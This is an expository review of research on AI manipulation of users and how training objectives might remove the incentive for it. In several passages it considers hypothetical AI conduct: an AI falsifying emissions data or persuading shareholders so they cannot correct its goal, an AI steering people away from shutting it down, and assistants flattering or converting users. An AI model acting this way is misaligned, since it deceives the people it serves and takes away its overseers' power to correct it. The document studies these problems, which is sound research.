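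A more realistic requirement is that the agent should gain nothing from such side effects. In principle, a path-specific objective could express this. Suppose 80% of patients agree to an operation if they hear about the chance of survival first, and 60% if they hear about the chance of death first. If the designers score both versions as though a coin toss had decided the order, each scores 70%. An agent rewarded for agreement then has no reason to prefer either order, though it still has a reason to select favourable evidence.

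All this requires a detailed causal model of a person. The model has to separate a message's content from how it is expressed, and predict what this user would have believed if the same content had been worded differently. It also needs a standard for responding well to evidence. Renzo, for example, defines manipulation as interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. But reasons can be moral or self-interested, and the reasons people think they have can differ from the ones they actually have, so designers would have to say which ones count. Carroll and colleagues warn that even without these complications, it is often unclear which variables and arrows a causal influence diagram should include.

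Trust is another difficulty. Few patients can assess a clinical trial, so most rely on what someone tells them about it. If an assistant's medical statements are right 95% of the time, they are strong evidence, but a patient who accepts them has assessed only the source. Requiring people to check every argument themselves would rule out most expert advice, but accepting the assistant's word as evidence lets it change beliefs without offering any reasons. Sceptics go further and deny that any formal condition can separate advice from manipulation.

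The rule also forbids some influence that people might welcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Cohen counts soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means as manipulation, though usually a harmless kind. An assistant that calmed an anxious user before explaining a test result would break the rule. Many philosophers think other considerations can outweigh the wrong in manipulation. Designers could write exceptions, such as for pressure that users have asked for, but each exception restores a means of influence that the rule had removed.

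### A definition for language agents

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapted the philosophers' accounts to AI systems that act only by producing text. They call a message manipulative if the person who receives it responds in a way that benefits the agent, and at least one of the following causes the response:

- something has bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
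- the person has adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person is under pressure, facing a cost from the agent for not doing what it says.

The definition doesn't require intent. Kenton and colleagues cite an argument that even human manipulators need not be aware of an intent to manipulate. The requirement that the agent benefits partly replaces a requirement of intent, since it separates manipulation that the agent's objective encourages from mere error. Designers often know the objective, so they can check whether a person's response increased the reward.

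In the business plan example, the flattering answer earned the higher rating, so the agent benefited. If the answer earned that rating by giving the user too high an opinion of the plan, it was manipulative, whether or not the model aimed to mislead anyone. The definition would not count an artificial version of Gorin's politician as manipulative, because it depends on how the message works and not on why the agent chose it.

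Carroll, Chan and colleagues counter that the training objective won't always reveal manipulation, so they recommend looking at the whole training setup. For example, a model trained to imitate internet text can learn manipulative habits from that text, even though its training doesn't reward it for how readers respond.

Kenton and colleagues themselves worry that the definition is too broad. It can include graphic images of the dangers of smoking, a story that plays on the emotions, and a joke that works by briefly misleading the listener. They suggest that some of these might not count if the agent makes clear that it is offering entertainment. Otherwise they accept the breadth, because they would rather know about every such case and decide afterwards which ones to prevent. That is reasonable for a monitoring tool whose results people review. But if the definition were used as an automatic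 penalty in training, it could discourage jokes as well as flattery, since a good joke can also earn a thumbs-up.

### Developers' written rules

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It describes manipulation as influencing people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may use evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may also appeal to emotion or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant, which would allow the carbon monoxide warning. Claude may not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bribe them into believing something. A separate rule against deception covers selective emphasis, so it would forbid mentioning only the three tests that the vacuum cleaner passed.

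Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that the line between manipulative and respectful influence can be ethically complicated. As a rule of thumb, they treat it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects that the person would be upset to find out. This test handles some of the hard cases quite well. A surgeon would be reluctant to tell a patient, "I mentioned survival first because that makes you likelier to agree." Voters might be upset to learn why Gorin's politician chose her arguments. But a model applying the test has to judge its own methods and predict someone else's reaction, and it could be wrong about both.

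Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking. Because Claude talks to so many people, they worry about excessive dependence on AI and about people's views becoming more alike. Limiting influence to reasons and evidence would not fully address these worries, because if a model gave millions of people the same good argument, each of them could change their mind for good reasons and society would still lose some variety of opinion.

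In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI made a matching commitment not to let people use its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy". In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them is human agency, which means making people better able to understand things and to make and act on their own choices.

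Human agency in this sense is an outcome, so manipulation can sometimes promote it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later widens her choice of careers. Honesty and transparency, another of OpenAI's five values, would rule out some forms of this manipulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to help a model with difficult cases.

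### Resisting pressure while following evidence

In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) made the distinction between evidence and pressure measurable, though they studied users' influence on a model rather than a model's influence on users. They want a model to keep its answer when a user merely insists, but to change it when the user supplies real evidence.

Ordinary conversations mix pressure with evidence, because a user who disagrees may be applying pressure and may also know something. To separate them, Yang and Yeung built test cases about a hidden fact with two equally likely values. The model gets clues of stated strength, so the correct level of confidence can be calculated. A user then disagrees with the model. The same disagreement counts as evidence if the case describes the user as reliable, and as pressure if it gives the model no such reason to change its answer.

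Without any intervention, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its answer under pressure 77% of the time. Yang and Yeung compared several remedies on two scores, how often the model resisted pressure and how often it updated correctly on evidence:

| Method | Resisted pressure | Updated on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28% | 88% |
| Training only to resist pressure | 100% | 1% |
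| Pushing the model's internal activity in one fixed direction | 53% | 57% |
| Yang and Yeung's method, two runs | 100% | 100% |
| Yang and Yeung's method, one run | 73% | 97% |

The method runs the model on the real prompt and on a copy that keeps the evidence but leaves out the pressure. In the late layers, where the answer takes shape, it then replaces part of the model's internal activity in the real run with the corresponding activity from the copy. As in a path-specific effect, the evidence has its normal influence while the pressure has only the influence it would have under a baseline.

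Yang and Yeung treat the perfect scores as an upper bound because somebody had to write a copy of each prompt without the pressure. This is easy when the pressure is a separate sentence and much harder when one sentence contains both pressure and evidence. The one-run version needs no copy but resists pressure less well.

Yang and Yeung also tried the two-run method on ordinary multiple-choice questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without the method, the models gave in to insistent users 58% to 90% of the time. The method prevented this in every case. In another test, the user pushed a wrong answer while the prompt contained a reliable correction. With the method, the models followed the correction 68% to 87% of the time, up from 57% to 73%. They did not test larger models.

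To measure an assistant's influence on its users in the same way, researchers would have to know what each person would have concluded from the same evidence without flattery or pressure. They can't test the same person both ways, but they could randomly assign people to see the evidence alone or with flattery, then compare the groups' averages. They would need both scores here too, because an assistant that never changed anyone's mind would count as perfectly safe under a penalty on change, but would be as useless to someone with a false belief as the model that updated on 1% of the evidence.

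## The case that no list of permitted variables is enough

Yang and Yeung could measure how well a model distinguished evidence from pressure because they had decided beforehand which messages counted as which. Sceptics argue that somebody always has to make this kind of decision, and that it can't be derived from a causal diagram. Two systems could change two people by the same steps and to the same degree, yet we might approve of one and condemn the other. If so, a designer who lists permitted variables or paths is deciding which influence is legitimate, and needs reasons from outside the diagram.

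### When the person's judgement changes too

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead use a separate reward function for each *cognitive state* the person could be in. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything that affects how the person judges things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds θ to the usual states s and actions a. The transition function gives the probabilities of the next θ as well as the next s, and R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score the person would give the step from s to s′ under action a if they were in cognitive state θ.

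A person in one cognitive state can judge what should happen to them in another, as when someone asks a friend in the afternoon not to let them drive home from a party that night. Every step therefore has a separate score for each cognitive state the person could be in. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by all of these scores.

Bob, the user who would come to enjoy conspiracy theories after some exposure, is in such a situation. His scores for each step are:

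| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob after exposure | −100 | 100 |

Exposure puts Bob in the second state, and a step without it returns him to the first.

Suppose the AI maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, much as a recommender maximizes total clicks. Over H steps, constant exposure totals −100 + 100(H − 1) and doing nothing totals 10H. With two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so the AI leaves Bob alone. With three or more, constant exposure has the higher total (100 against 30 for three steps), so the AI exposes him every time. If one version of Bob scored all three steps, the result would depend on which version did the scoring, and the model gives no reason to prefer either. The present Bob would give constant exposure −300 and inaction 30, while the converted Bob would give them 300 and −300.

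One possible objection is that if Bob really dreads spending years as a conspiracy theorist, he should report a number much lower than −100, which would remove the AI's gain. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own numbers to protect the life he has come to like, and the two could keep changing their numbers to outweigh each other forever.

Another suggestion is to treat Bob's cognitive state as part of the state of the world and write a single reward function that depends on it. But whoever writes that function must still decide which version of Bob scores each step. The obvious choice is the Bob of that moment, which is the choice that led to his conversion. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have decided how to combine the scores, an ordinary decision process with one reward function can represent their decision, but this result doesn't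 determine how the scores should be combined.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is on the couch, tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the trainer nudges her, she exercises and feels energized. She then scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

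Every number and transition is the same as in Bob's case. Yet many people who would object to converting Bob would want the trainer to nudge Diana. Others would say that she has asked for peace and should have it. An AI following a rule based only on the formal structure would treat Bob and Diana identically, so for anyone who sides with the original Bob and the energized Diana, no such rule can be right about both.

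Carroll and colleagues concede that this depends on what the model leaves out. A fuller description would include the facts that the conspiracy theories are false and that exercise is healthy. Someone who favours influence through reasons and evidence could add a variable for evidence, which would rule out Bob's exposure. But the same rule might also forbid a nudge off the couch, since a nudge needn't contain any argument. To allow the nudge and forbid the exposure, the designer would have to add a variable for health or truth and decide that it matters. The example therefore shows that structure alone cannot settle whether influence is legitimate. Once someone has made that decision, a graph can still help by showing where it has to be enforced.

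### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in which version of the person scores each step. Their other examples show failures that Bob's case doesn't.

In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that maximizes reward according to Derek's initial preferences keeps encouraging him to write, and once he is an unhappy poet, he scores each step at −10. The AI gains nothing from changing his preferences, because only the original ones count toward its reward, but becoming a poet changes them anyway. A designer could therefore completely remove the instrumental control incentive on Derek's preferences and still produce this result.

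An AI that scores outcomes by people's initial preferences can also have a reason to keep those preferences from changing, like the recommender that gained by keeping a football fan away from opera. In a cooking game, a robot would stop a player from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when the onion would raise the team's score, because the player would come to enjoy that job.

The table lists all eight notions, with existing methods that resemble them.

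| Notion | Whose judgement scores each step | Similar methods | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Recommenders that maximize total clicks | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Chatbot training on ratings that people give after reading an answer | Converts Bob even in one step, because only the converted Bob has a say |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | A frozen model of the user's tastes | Makes Derek a poet; keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
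| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become with an inactive AI | Path-specific objectives; penalties based on a random feed | Makes Derek a poet; gives up on helping people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the AI may not alter how they change | None; a new proposal | Does nothing in most of the examples |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, for the next step only | Recommenders that maximize the next click | Shows clickbait; can't plan ahead |
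| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Correcting for people's biases; asking what they would want if they knew more | Somebody has to choose the version; can still make Derek a poet |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, all of whom must find the policy at least as good as inaction | None; a new proposal | Does nothing for Bob or Diana |

Across five examples, only the constrained notion and ParetoUD avoid every outcome that Carroll and colleagues mark as undesirable, mostly because the AI leaves people alone under them. Carroll and colleagues built the examples to expose flaws, so the table shows that each notion can fail, not how often it would. They also assumed that the AI already knows every reward function and how it changes, so knowing more about people would not by itself solve the problem. A real system would have to learn these things.

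An AI's influence can be unpleasant for a person even if all his possible selves prefer it. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and scores this at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI could make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD permits this because every possible Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But the anxious Charlie scores his new life at −5, since he is worried and still misses his target. Each possible Charlie treats his own level of anxiety as fixed when comparing the two policies, so none of them counts the harm of becoming anxious.

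### Values that depend on how somebody asks

Bob at least has definite preferences at each moment. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* that people often don't. In a 1950 survey of Americans, 36% agreed that communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be able to do the same in the Soviet Union. When the questions came in the opposite order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% the communist ones.

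Armstrong thinks asking which answer was the real one is a mistake. Some people presumably had settled views, but most had a mild attachment to both press freedom and their country, and the first question brought one of these to mind. An assistant discussing the subject would have to raise one of the two cases first. Its designers could average the results from the two orders, as with the surgeon's two wordings, but the resulting 54.5% for the communist journalists would be their own invention rather than a discovery about what Americans wanted.

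The same looseness creates a dilemma for any AI meant to serve human values. If people's future values depend on chance events, a powerful AI can change those values by arranging the events. But if the AI disregards the events, the values that remain are too indefinite to guide it. Armstrong says this realization prompted a search for ways to prevent the manipulation, which is the problem that uninfluenceable learning processes address. A designer can keep the AI's actions from affecting such a process, but still has to choose what counts as the right answer.

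Choosing what counts as someone's values can't be neutral either. Armstrong asks whether how we behave when drunk reveals our true values, and answers by asking whether we want it to. If people's drunk and sober values differ, somebody has to decide whether the drunk ones count, and will probably judge by their sober values.

An agent could try to avoid the problem by serving the preferences people would have if they were well informed, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this covers only changes due to learning. People's values also change through drift, deliberate effort and transforming experiences, and the new values needn't be any better informed or more rational than the old ones. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual conditions for ideal preferences, such as time to reflect and freedom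 from pressure, already favour one kind of self, although some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives.

If manipulation means moving people away from their real values, the term is as vague as the idea of real values. Teachers and swindlers both simplify, leave things out and put the main point first. We tell them apart by whether the listener ends up understanding what matters, and what matters depends on values. The argument is strongest for subjects people have thought little about, where Armstrong expects opinions to change most easily. It is much weaker as a defence of a system that turns someone against their own children.

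### Can an indifferent AI explain anything?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, examines definitions proposed up to 2025 and finds none that would work. Byrnes notes that if someone lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we tend to feel that the liar pressed it, using you as an instrument. We trace the act back to whoever freely chose it, and treat that choice as if it had no causes. But all choices have causes, and a well-informed AI would know this. The better it could predict people, the less use it would have for the idea of leaving a decision to them.

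Counsel and manipulation can both change what a person wants, and Byrnes thinks we're more likely to call an interaction counsel if we like it and manipulation if we don't.

Several proposed definitions fail to separate good advice from brainwashing. Penalizing large effects doesn't work, because good advice can change someone's life just as much. Another proposal defines an agent as something whose goals are easier to predict than the steps it takes towards them, but someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips could pursue them cleverly and still fit that definition. Byrnes takes more seriously the idea of comparing an AI's influence with what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection. But it isn't clear that such reflection would have a definite result, or that the person would stay sane, and Byrnes doesn't know how to train an AI to care about this standard.

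The proposal closest to removing the incentive is an AI that provides information but has no preference about what people end up wanting. Byrnes says this fits ordinary intuitions well, but rejects it because such an AI couldn't explain anything new and difficult. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and tries again with a better example. This means aiming for particular beliefs, and beliefs affect desires. Suppose a researcher's safety plan has a subtle flaw. An AI that didn't care what the researcher believed might mention the flaw once, obscurely, and move on. One that did care would keep looking for a clearer explanation until the researcher understood, and would probably expect the researcher to drop the plan as a result.

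The objection is weaker when the subject has little to do with what the listener wants. A tutor can care whether a student understands fractions and have nothing to gain from influencing the student's politics, and a path-specific objective could in principle keep the two apart. Understanding and desires can't be separated this way for the safety plan, or for much medical advice, because the explanation is meant to change what the person tries to do. The designers would have to allow influence on desires that comes through understanding, and then define understanding.

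A reader of Byrnes's review suggests that a usable definition of non-manipulation probably exists, because any mind that solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones needs a way to stop the parts from overwriting each other's goals. If so, a capable AI would already contain a working form of non-manipulation. Byrnes doubts that human minds have such separate parts. For example, someone working out how to dry a sweater for a party keeps the party in mind, so they don't shrink the sweater in a hot dryer. The reader's argument is a reason to keep looking for a definition, but it doesn't provide one.

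### Asking people how they want to change

Some critics of purely causal methods think the missing information could come from the user. Ashton and Franklin (2022) write in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that "causal analysis alone won't cut it". A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them. A recommender that ended this dislike would cause a welcome preference shift, but one that scored meals by the researcher's original tastes would have no reason to try.

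People also care how they change, and Franklin and colleagues call these attitudes *preference-change preferences*. A person might be glad to grow fond of opera by going to it but object to acquiring the same taste through subliminal messages. Considering these preferences takes the method of influence into account without requiring one definition of a good method for everybody.

The proposal directly addresses the case of Bob and Diana. Before acting, the AI could ask each of them whether they want to become the person it would make them. Bob would presumably say no. Diana might say she wishes she felt like exercising. Their answers could differ even though their scores are identical. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly score a change from one reward function to another, and that allowing this might help capture autonomy and legitimate influence.

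Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could forecast how an item would change someone and ask for consent first, somewhat as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let them correct it. But consent is informed only if the forecast is accurate. When researchers tried to predict preference shifts in simulation, they made their largest errors on the recommenders that changed users most.

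It is also unclear which request an assistant should follow when people change their minds. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her earlier request expressed a meta-preference, so perhaps the assistant should refuse. But she may have reconsidered rather than given in to temptation. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, which leaves the assistant to judge how strong each one is.

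Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could get around the scheme by changing people's meta-preferences first. They don't know how easy this would be, but they regard meta-preferences as relatively stable. For example, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what you want for lunch without changing your wish to be healthy. Armstrong, by contrast, expects people's views about the principles behind their moral opinions to be even more open to chance than the opinions themselves, because most people have given those principles little thought. Both may be right, but about different meta-preferences. A wish to be healthy is familiar and often tested, but few people have a settled view on how far an AI should shape their politics. Where views are unsettled, the wording of the consent form could matter as much as the order of the questions did in 1950.

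Some readers of Byrnes's review also appeal to consent, noting that people knowingly ask therapists and coaches to change them. Another reader replies that quite a few clients later feel manipulated. They had consented expecting to welcome the results, without approving everything the therapist or coach might do. Consent therefore works best for limited, foreseeable changes, such as learning to like mushrooms.

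### Writing the choice down

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that designers have to make value judgements and want them to do so explicitly. The AI would try to improve the person's well-being within limits on how it may change them. Kanwal and Tran propose five:

- Inner coherence: the AI may not create too much conflict between the person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values.
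- Reflective endorsement: the person shouldn't look back on the whole course of events with too much regret.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences may not move too far, or too fast, from where they would have been under a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual errors behind the person's preferences may not be expected to grow.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

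The first three work as budgets. For bounded influence, let Δ_t be the distance at time t between the preferences that the person is expected to have with the AI and those expected under the baseline. The designers set a total budget B and a speed limit δ, and require

ΣΔ_t ≤ B, and Δ_t ≤ δ for every t

Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the setting. For an AI tutor, the baseline could be a human tutor, which avoids penalizing the AI for teaching.

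No single limit would be enough for Bob and Diana. Reflective endorsement uses the person's final preferences, so Bob passes once he is converted. Bounded influence doesn't distinguish Bob from Diana if their preferences move by the same amount. Epistemic integrity does, provided that the conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs and the workout doesn't do the same to Diana. It may also give the right answer for Charlie, if the AI has to exaggerate the danger of dehydration to frighten him.

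But keeping errors from growing doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose a saver believes that account A pays 1% and account B pays 2%, when they really pay 0.5% and 0.7%. An assistant corrects the figure for B and says nothing about A. None of the saver's beliefs is less accurate than before, but they now choose A and earn less. To forbid this, the designers would have to add a rule about which facts the assistant must mention, which raises the same problem of fair selection as the vacuum cleaner case.

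Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their five limits are the only correct ones. They acknowledge that a baseline without intervention fails when someone's preferences are already harmful, as in addiction. They leave the size of each budget, the way to measure preferences and the choice of baseline to later work, and report no experiments.

This is still the most direct reply to Armstrong, because it doesn't assume that neutral values already exist. Written limits also have an advantage over consent, since an AI can't loosen them by persuading the user. But it might get around them by distorting the evidence about the user. Kanwal and Tran's system has to infer beliefs and preferences from what people say and do, and a capable agent could influence that behaviour so that a large change looked small. The proposal therefore does less to answer Byrnes, who worries about an AI with a strong goal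 of its own and the skill to get around restrictions.

### Helping as people do

Human helpers have no general theory of legitimate influence either. Yet teachers, doctors and friends change people all the time, mostly in acceptable ways. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could make similarly acceptable trade-offs. They compare this to voting, where people use reasonable methods despite proofs that no perfect one exists.

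Byrnes considers a version of this reply, in which the AI learns which interactions people regard as good and sticks to those. But an AI could gradually shift people's standards along with their goals. Byrnes argues that people who learn how to change what others want generally use the skill, and call it inspiration or leadership. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulation but also wanted a particular outcome might likewise push society towards that outcome while regarding its efforts as helpful advice.

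In the discussion under the review, one reader recommends telling the AI not to do anything you would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases for you to rule on. Another replies that a clever AI could steer you away from ever asking the question that would make you shut it down. Who is right depends on whether the AI wants to follow the instruction more than anything else. If it does, human judgement may be good enough without a definition of manipulation. Otherwise, even a definition wouldn't help much, because the AI would look for gaps in it.

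Byrnes is concerned with future brain-like AI and declines to say whether the argument applies to language models. People may well notice bad influence from a music app or homework tutor with modest abilities in time to correct it, so the comparison with human helpers is reasonable there. The comparison weakens as systems become more persuasive. A human adviser has a limited number of clients and usually understands them little better than they understand themselves, while an assistant used by millions could learn from all its conversations which words persuade which people.

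Designers can still prohibit clear abuses without settling the borderline cases. A company could forbid its assistant to lie to users, threaten to withdraw its companionship, or discourage them from seeing their friends. Few people would need a theory of legitimate change to accept those rules. The rules wouldn't cover Diana on her couch, so the company would have to decide her case itself or ask her.

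## Does removing the incentive stop the influence?

Once a company has decided which parts of a person its assistant should leave alone, it still has to make the assistant leave them alone. Path-specific objectives are the most developed way to do this by removing the incentive. The argument that they keep people safe has four premises:

1. The user's state divides into a delicate part and a remainder that the agent may use.
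2. Designers can estimate the reward that an action would bring along the permitted paths alone.
3. Training on that estimate produces an agent that pursues it.
4. The delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it.

If all four are true, the agent has no reason to aim at the delicate state and will rarely harm it by accident. The mathematics proves only that an agent optimal for the path-specific objective has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. Whether that protects anyone depends on the premises, which are claims about people and training.

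### Splitting a person's beliefs

In the simulated feed that Farquhar and colleagues used, tastes and loyalty were separate variables because programmers had written them that way. Real people's beliefs may be too closely connected to separate.

Suppose a health assistant should inform patients about a drug but have no incentive to change their trust in doctors. A patient asks about a side effect, and the true answer is that many doctors knew about it and kept quiet. To score that answer, the designers have to estimate how the patient would rate it if they believed it but still trusted doctors as much as before. Few patients would react that way, because the answer gives them a reason to trust doctors less. The designers could treat beliefs about the drug as delicate too, but then the assistant would get no credit for anything it achieves by informing patients.

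There is a further problem if the assistant learns its reward from the user. Designs for preventing reward tampering often assume that the user's true wishes are fixed and that the agent can corrupt only its own record of them. If the agent's arguments can change the wishes themselves, the causal graph gains a path from the agent's actions through those wishes to its reward. Several designs that worked in the diamonds-and-rocks experiment then look worse:

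| Design | What happens if the agent can change what the user wants |
|---|---|
| Judges the future by its present reward function, and plans for corrections | May gain by stopping the user from changing their mind |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, but ignores corrections when planning | Gains nothing by changing the user, but may act erratically when a correction arrives |
| Learns the true reward directly from the user's feedback | May gain by making the user want something easier |
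| Uses the reward function it would have learned under a fixed, safe policy | Gains nothing, but designers must predict how the user's beliefs would have developed |
| Path-specific objective | Gains nothing, if designers can separate the delicate beliefs from the rest |

Suppose an AI runs a company whose shareholders want as much profit as possible. Evidence then emerges that the company contributes to global warming, and if the shareholders saw it, they would accept lower profits to cut emissions. If the AI judges future outcomes by its current goal and plans for the possibility that the shareholders will correct that goal, it has a reason to falsify the emissions data or persuade the shareholders that global warming isn't real. It can do either without changing its own reward program. This conclusion comes from the graph, which can't show how strong the incentive would be.

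One way to avoid splitting beliefs is to use people's feedback only to train a new model from scratch, never the model that produced the answers they rated. Anthropic has trained assistants in rounds like this, though for other reasons. A model trained this way gains nothing by changing the people who rate its answers, because their ratings only train its successor. But flattering answers can still get high ratings, and the successor will learn from them.

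Another suggestion is to train a model to summarize how an argument is meant to change its reader's beliefs, so that people can read the summary before deciding whether to read the argument. This assumes that the summary is accurate and that reading "this will make you distrust your doctor" is less persuasive than reading the argument. It would also take people roughly twice as long.

### When one variable stands in for another

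Even after designers agree on a split, the agent may keep doing what it did before. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* credits Armstrong and Gorman with identifying the problem in 2021. Their example is a mobile game that earns money when players buy weapons. An AI picks each new player's first opponent. If it picks a better player with an expensive weapon, the newcomer loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys one. The designers score each match by what the newcomer would have spent with their original ranking of the weapons, to remove the AI's incentive to change that ranking.

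In one version, the AI matches newcomers with either an opponent who has a plain longsword or an equally skilled one who has a flashy sword. The two swords are equally good, and newcomers initially know this. Suppose the longsword costs $5 and the flashy one $20. Losing to either opponent teaches newcomers that swords are useful, but losing to the flashy sword also convinces them that it is the better weapon, so they buy it. If they still believed the swords were equally good, they would buy the cheaper one after either match. Scored on that basis, both matches get 5, so the AI gains nothing by choosing the manipulative match but also has no reason to avoid it.

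Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace, which is also exactly as good as the longsword and also costs $20. People use maces and swords differently, so seeing a weapon in action also teaches newcomers how to use it:

| Opponent's weapon | What the newcomer learns to use | Newcomer's ranking | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Equal | $5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | $20 |
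| Mace, with the original ranking put back | Mace | Equal | Never observed |

The AI has to guess the last row, which gives the score for the mace match. At least two rules fit the data equally well. One is that newcomers buy the mace if they rank it higher, which gives a score of 5. Another is that they buy whichever weapon they have learned to use, which gives a score of 20. With the second rule, the AI goes on arranging the manipulative match. Its calculation leaves out the newcomers' changed ranking but uses their knowledge as a proxy for it.

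The two versions differ in mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If half the newcomers get each match, knowledge and ranking share 0 bits in the sword version, because everyone learns the same thing. In the mace version they share 1 bit, because each can be worked out from the other. Armstrong and Gorman expect that whenever the two share information, the method will generally either fail to remove the manipulation or make the AI's behaviour unpredictable.

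More data of the same kind may not help much. Among millions of newcomers, a few will see the mace and keep their original ranking, but they will be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how strong the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then choose everybody's opponent based on the artist's spending. An experiment would be more useful. The company could teach some newcomers to use the mace in a tutorial with no defeat, so that they learn the skill without changing their ranking. If they then bought the longsword, the rule based on knowledge would be wrong.

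### Replies to the game example

Everitt and colleagues note that instrumental control incentives "do not consider side-effects". They added "instrumental" to the original term, "control incentive", to stress that the concept covers only what an agent uses as a means to reward. The journal-length version of *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduces a separate concept, the impact incentive, for variables that an agent will affect "intentionally or otherwise".

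This reply is right that the theorem doesn't rule out side effects, but that doesn't repair the safety argument. Most side effects are unrelated to why an action scores well, so there is some hope that they will be small or will point in different directions. In the mace game, however, the AI arranges the harmful match because it scores highly, and it scores highly because the newcomers in the data had changed their ranking. The AI therefore behaves just as it would if it were trying to change the ranking. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call such influence "incentivized side-effects" and say it needs more research.

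Another reply keeps the method but redraws the diagram, adding an arrow from knowledge to ranking. It also adds one straight from the match to purchases, because an opponent can affect spending in other ways, such as by stealing equipment that the newcomer then has to replace. Designers can then treat knowledge as delicate too, and score the mace match as though the newcomer had learned nothing from it. They can do the same for any other variable that might stand in for ranking. Each addition makes the AI worse at raising sales, until it would be simpler to pick opponents at random.

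Random opponents might be fine for a game, but the health assistant can't give random answers. Freezing knowledge also doesn't fix the estimate by itself. Every newcomer who faced the mace paid $20, so a rule based only on the opponent's weapon would fit the data too, and it would also favour the manipulative match. The designers would still need an experiment to distinguish that rule from other explanations of the data.

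### Scores that no experiment can reveal

The tutorial could work because the game is over in one step and every newcomer reacts in the same way. With more steps and more varied people, even unlimited experiments may not reveal the right score. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, showed that this happens when the action affects some variable along a permitted path, and that variable affects the outcome along both a permitted path and a blocked one. They call the variable a *recanting witness* because it has to take its value under one action along one path and its value under another action along the other. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the same limit as a rule that each arrow out of the action may carry only one version of the action.

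One example is a recommender that can open with a cliffhanger or an ordinary post, which is the default. In trials, two thirds of readers make a long visit after the cliffhanger and one third after the ordinary post. Long visits give readers a taste for the site's videos, and the designers treat this taste as delicate. Readers click on a video only if they make a long visit and have the taste.

To score the cliffhanger, the designers combine the visit that would follow the cliffhanger with the taste that would follow the ordinary post. They therefore need to know how many readers would make a long visit in both cases. Here are two possible populations, each with three equally common types of reader:

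| | Type 1 makes a long visit after | Type 2 makes a long visit after | Type 3 makes a long visit after | Score of the cliffhanger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | The ordinary post only | The cliffhanger only | The cliffhanger only | 0 |
| Population B | Either post | The cliffhanger only | Neither post | 1/3 |

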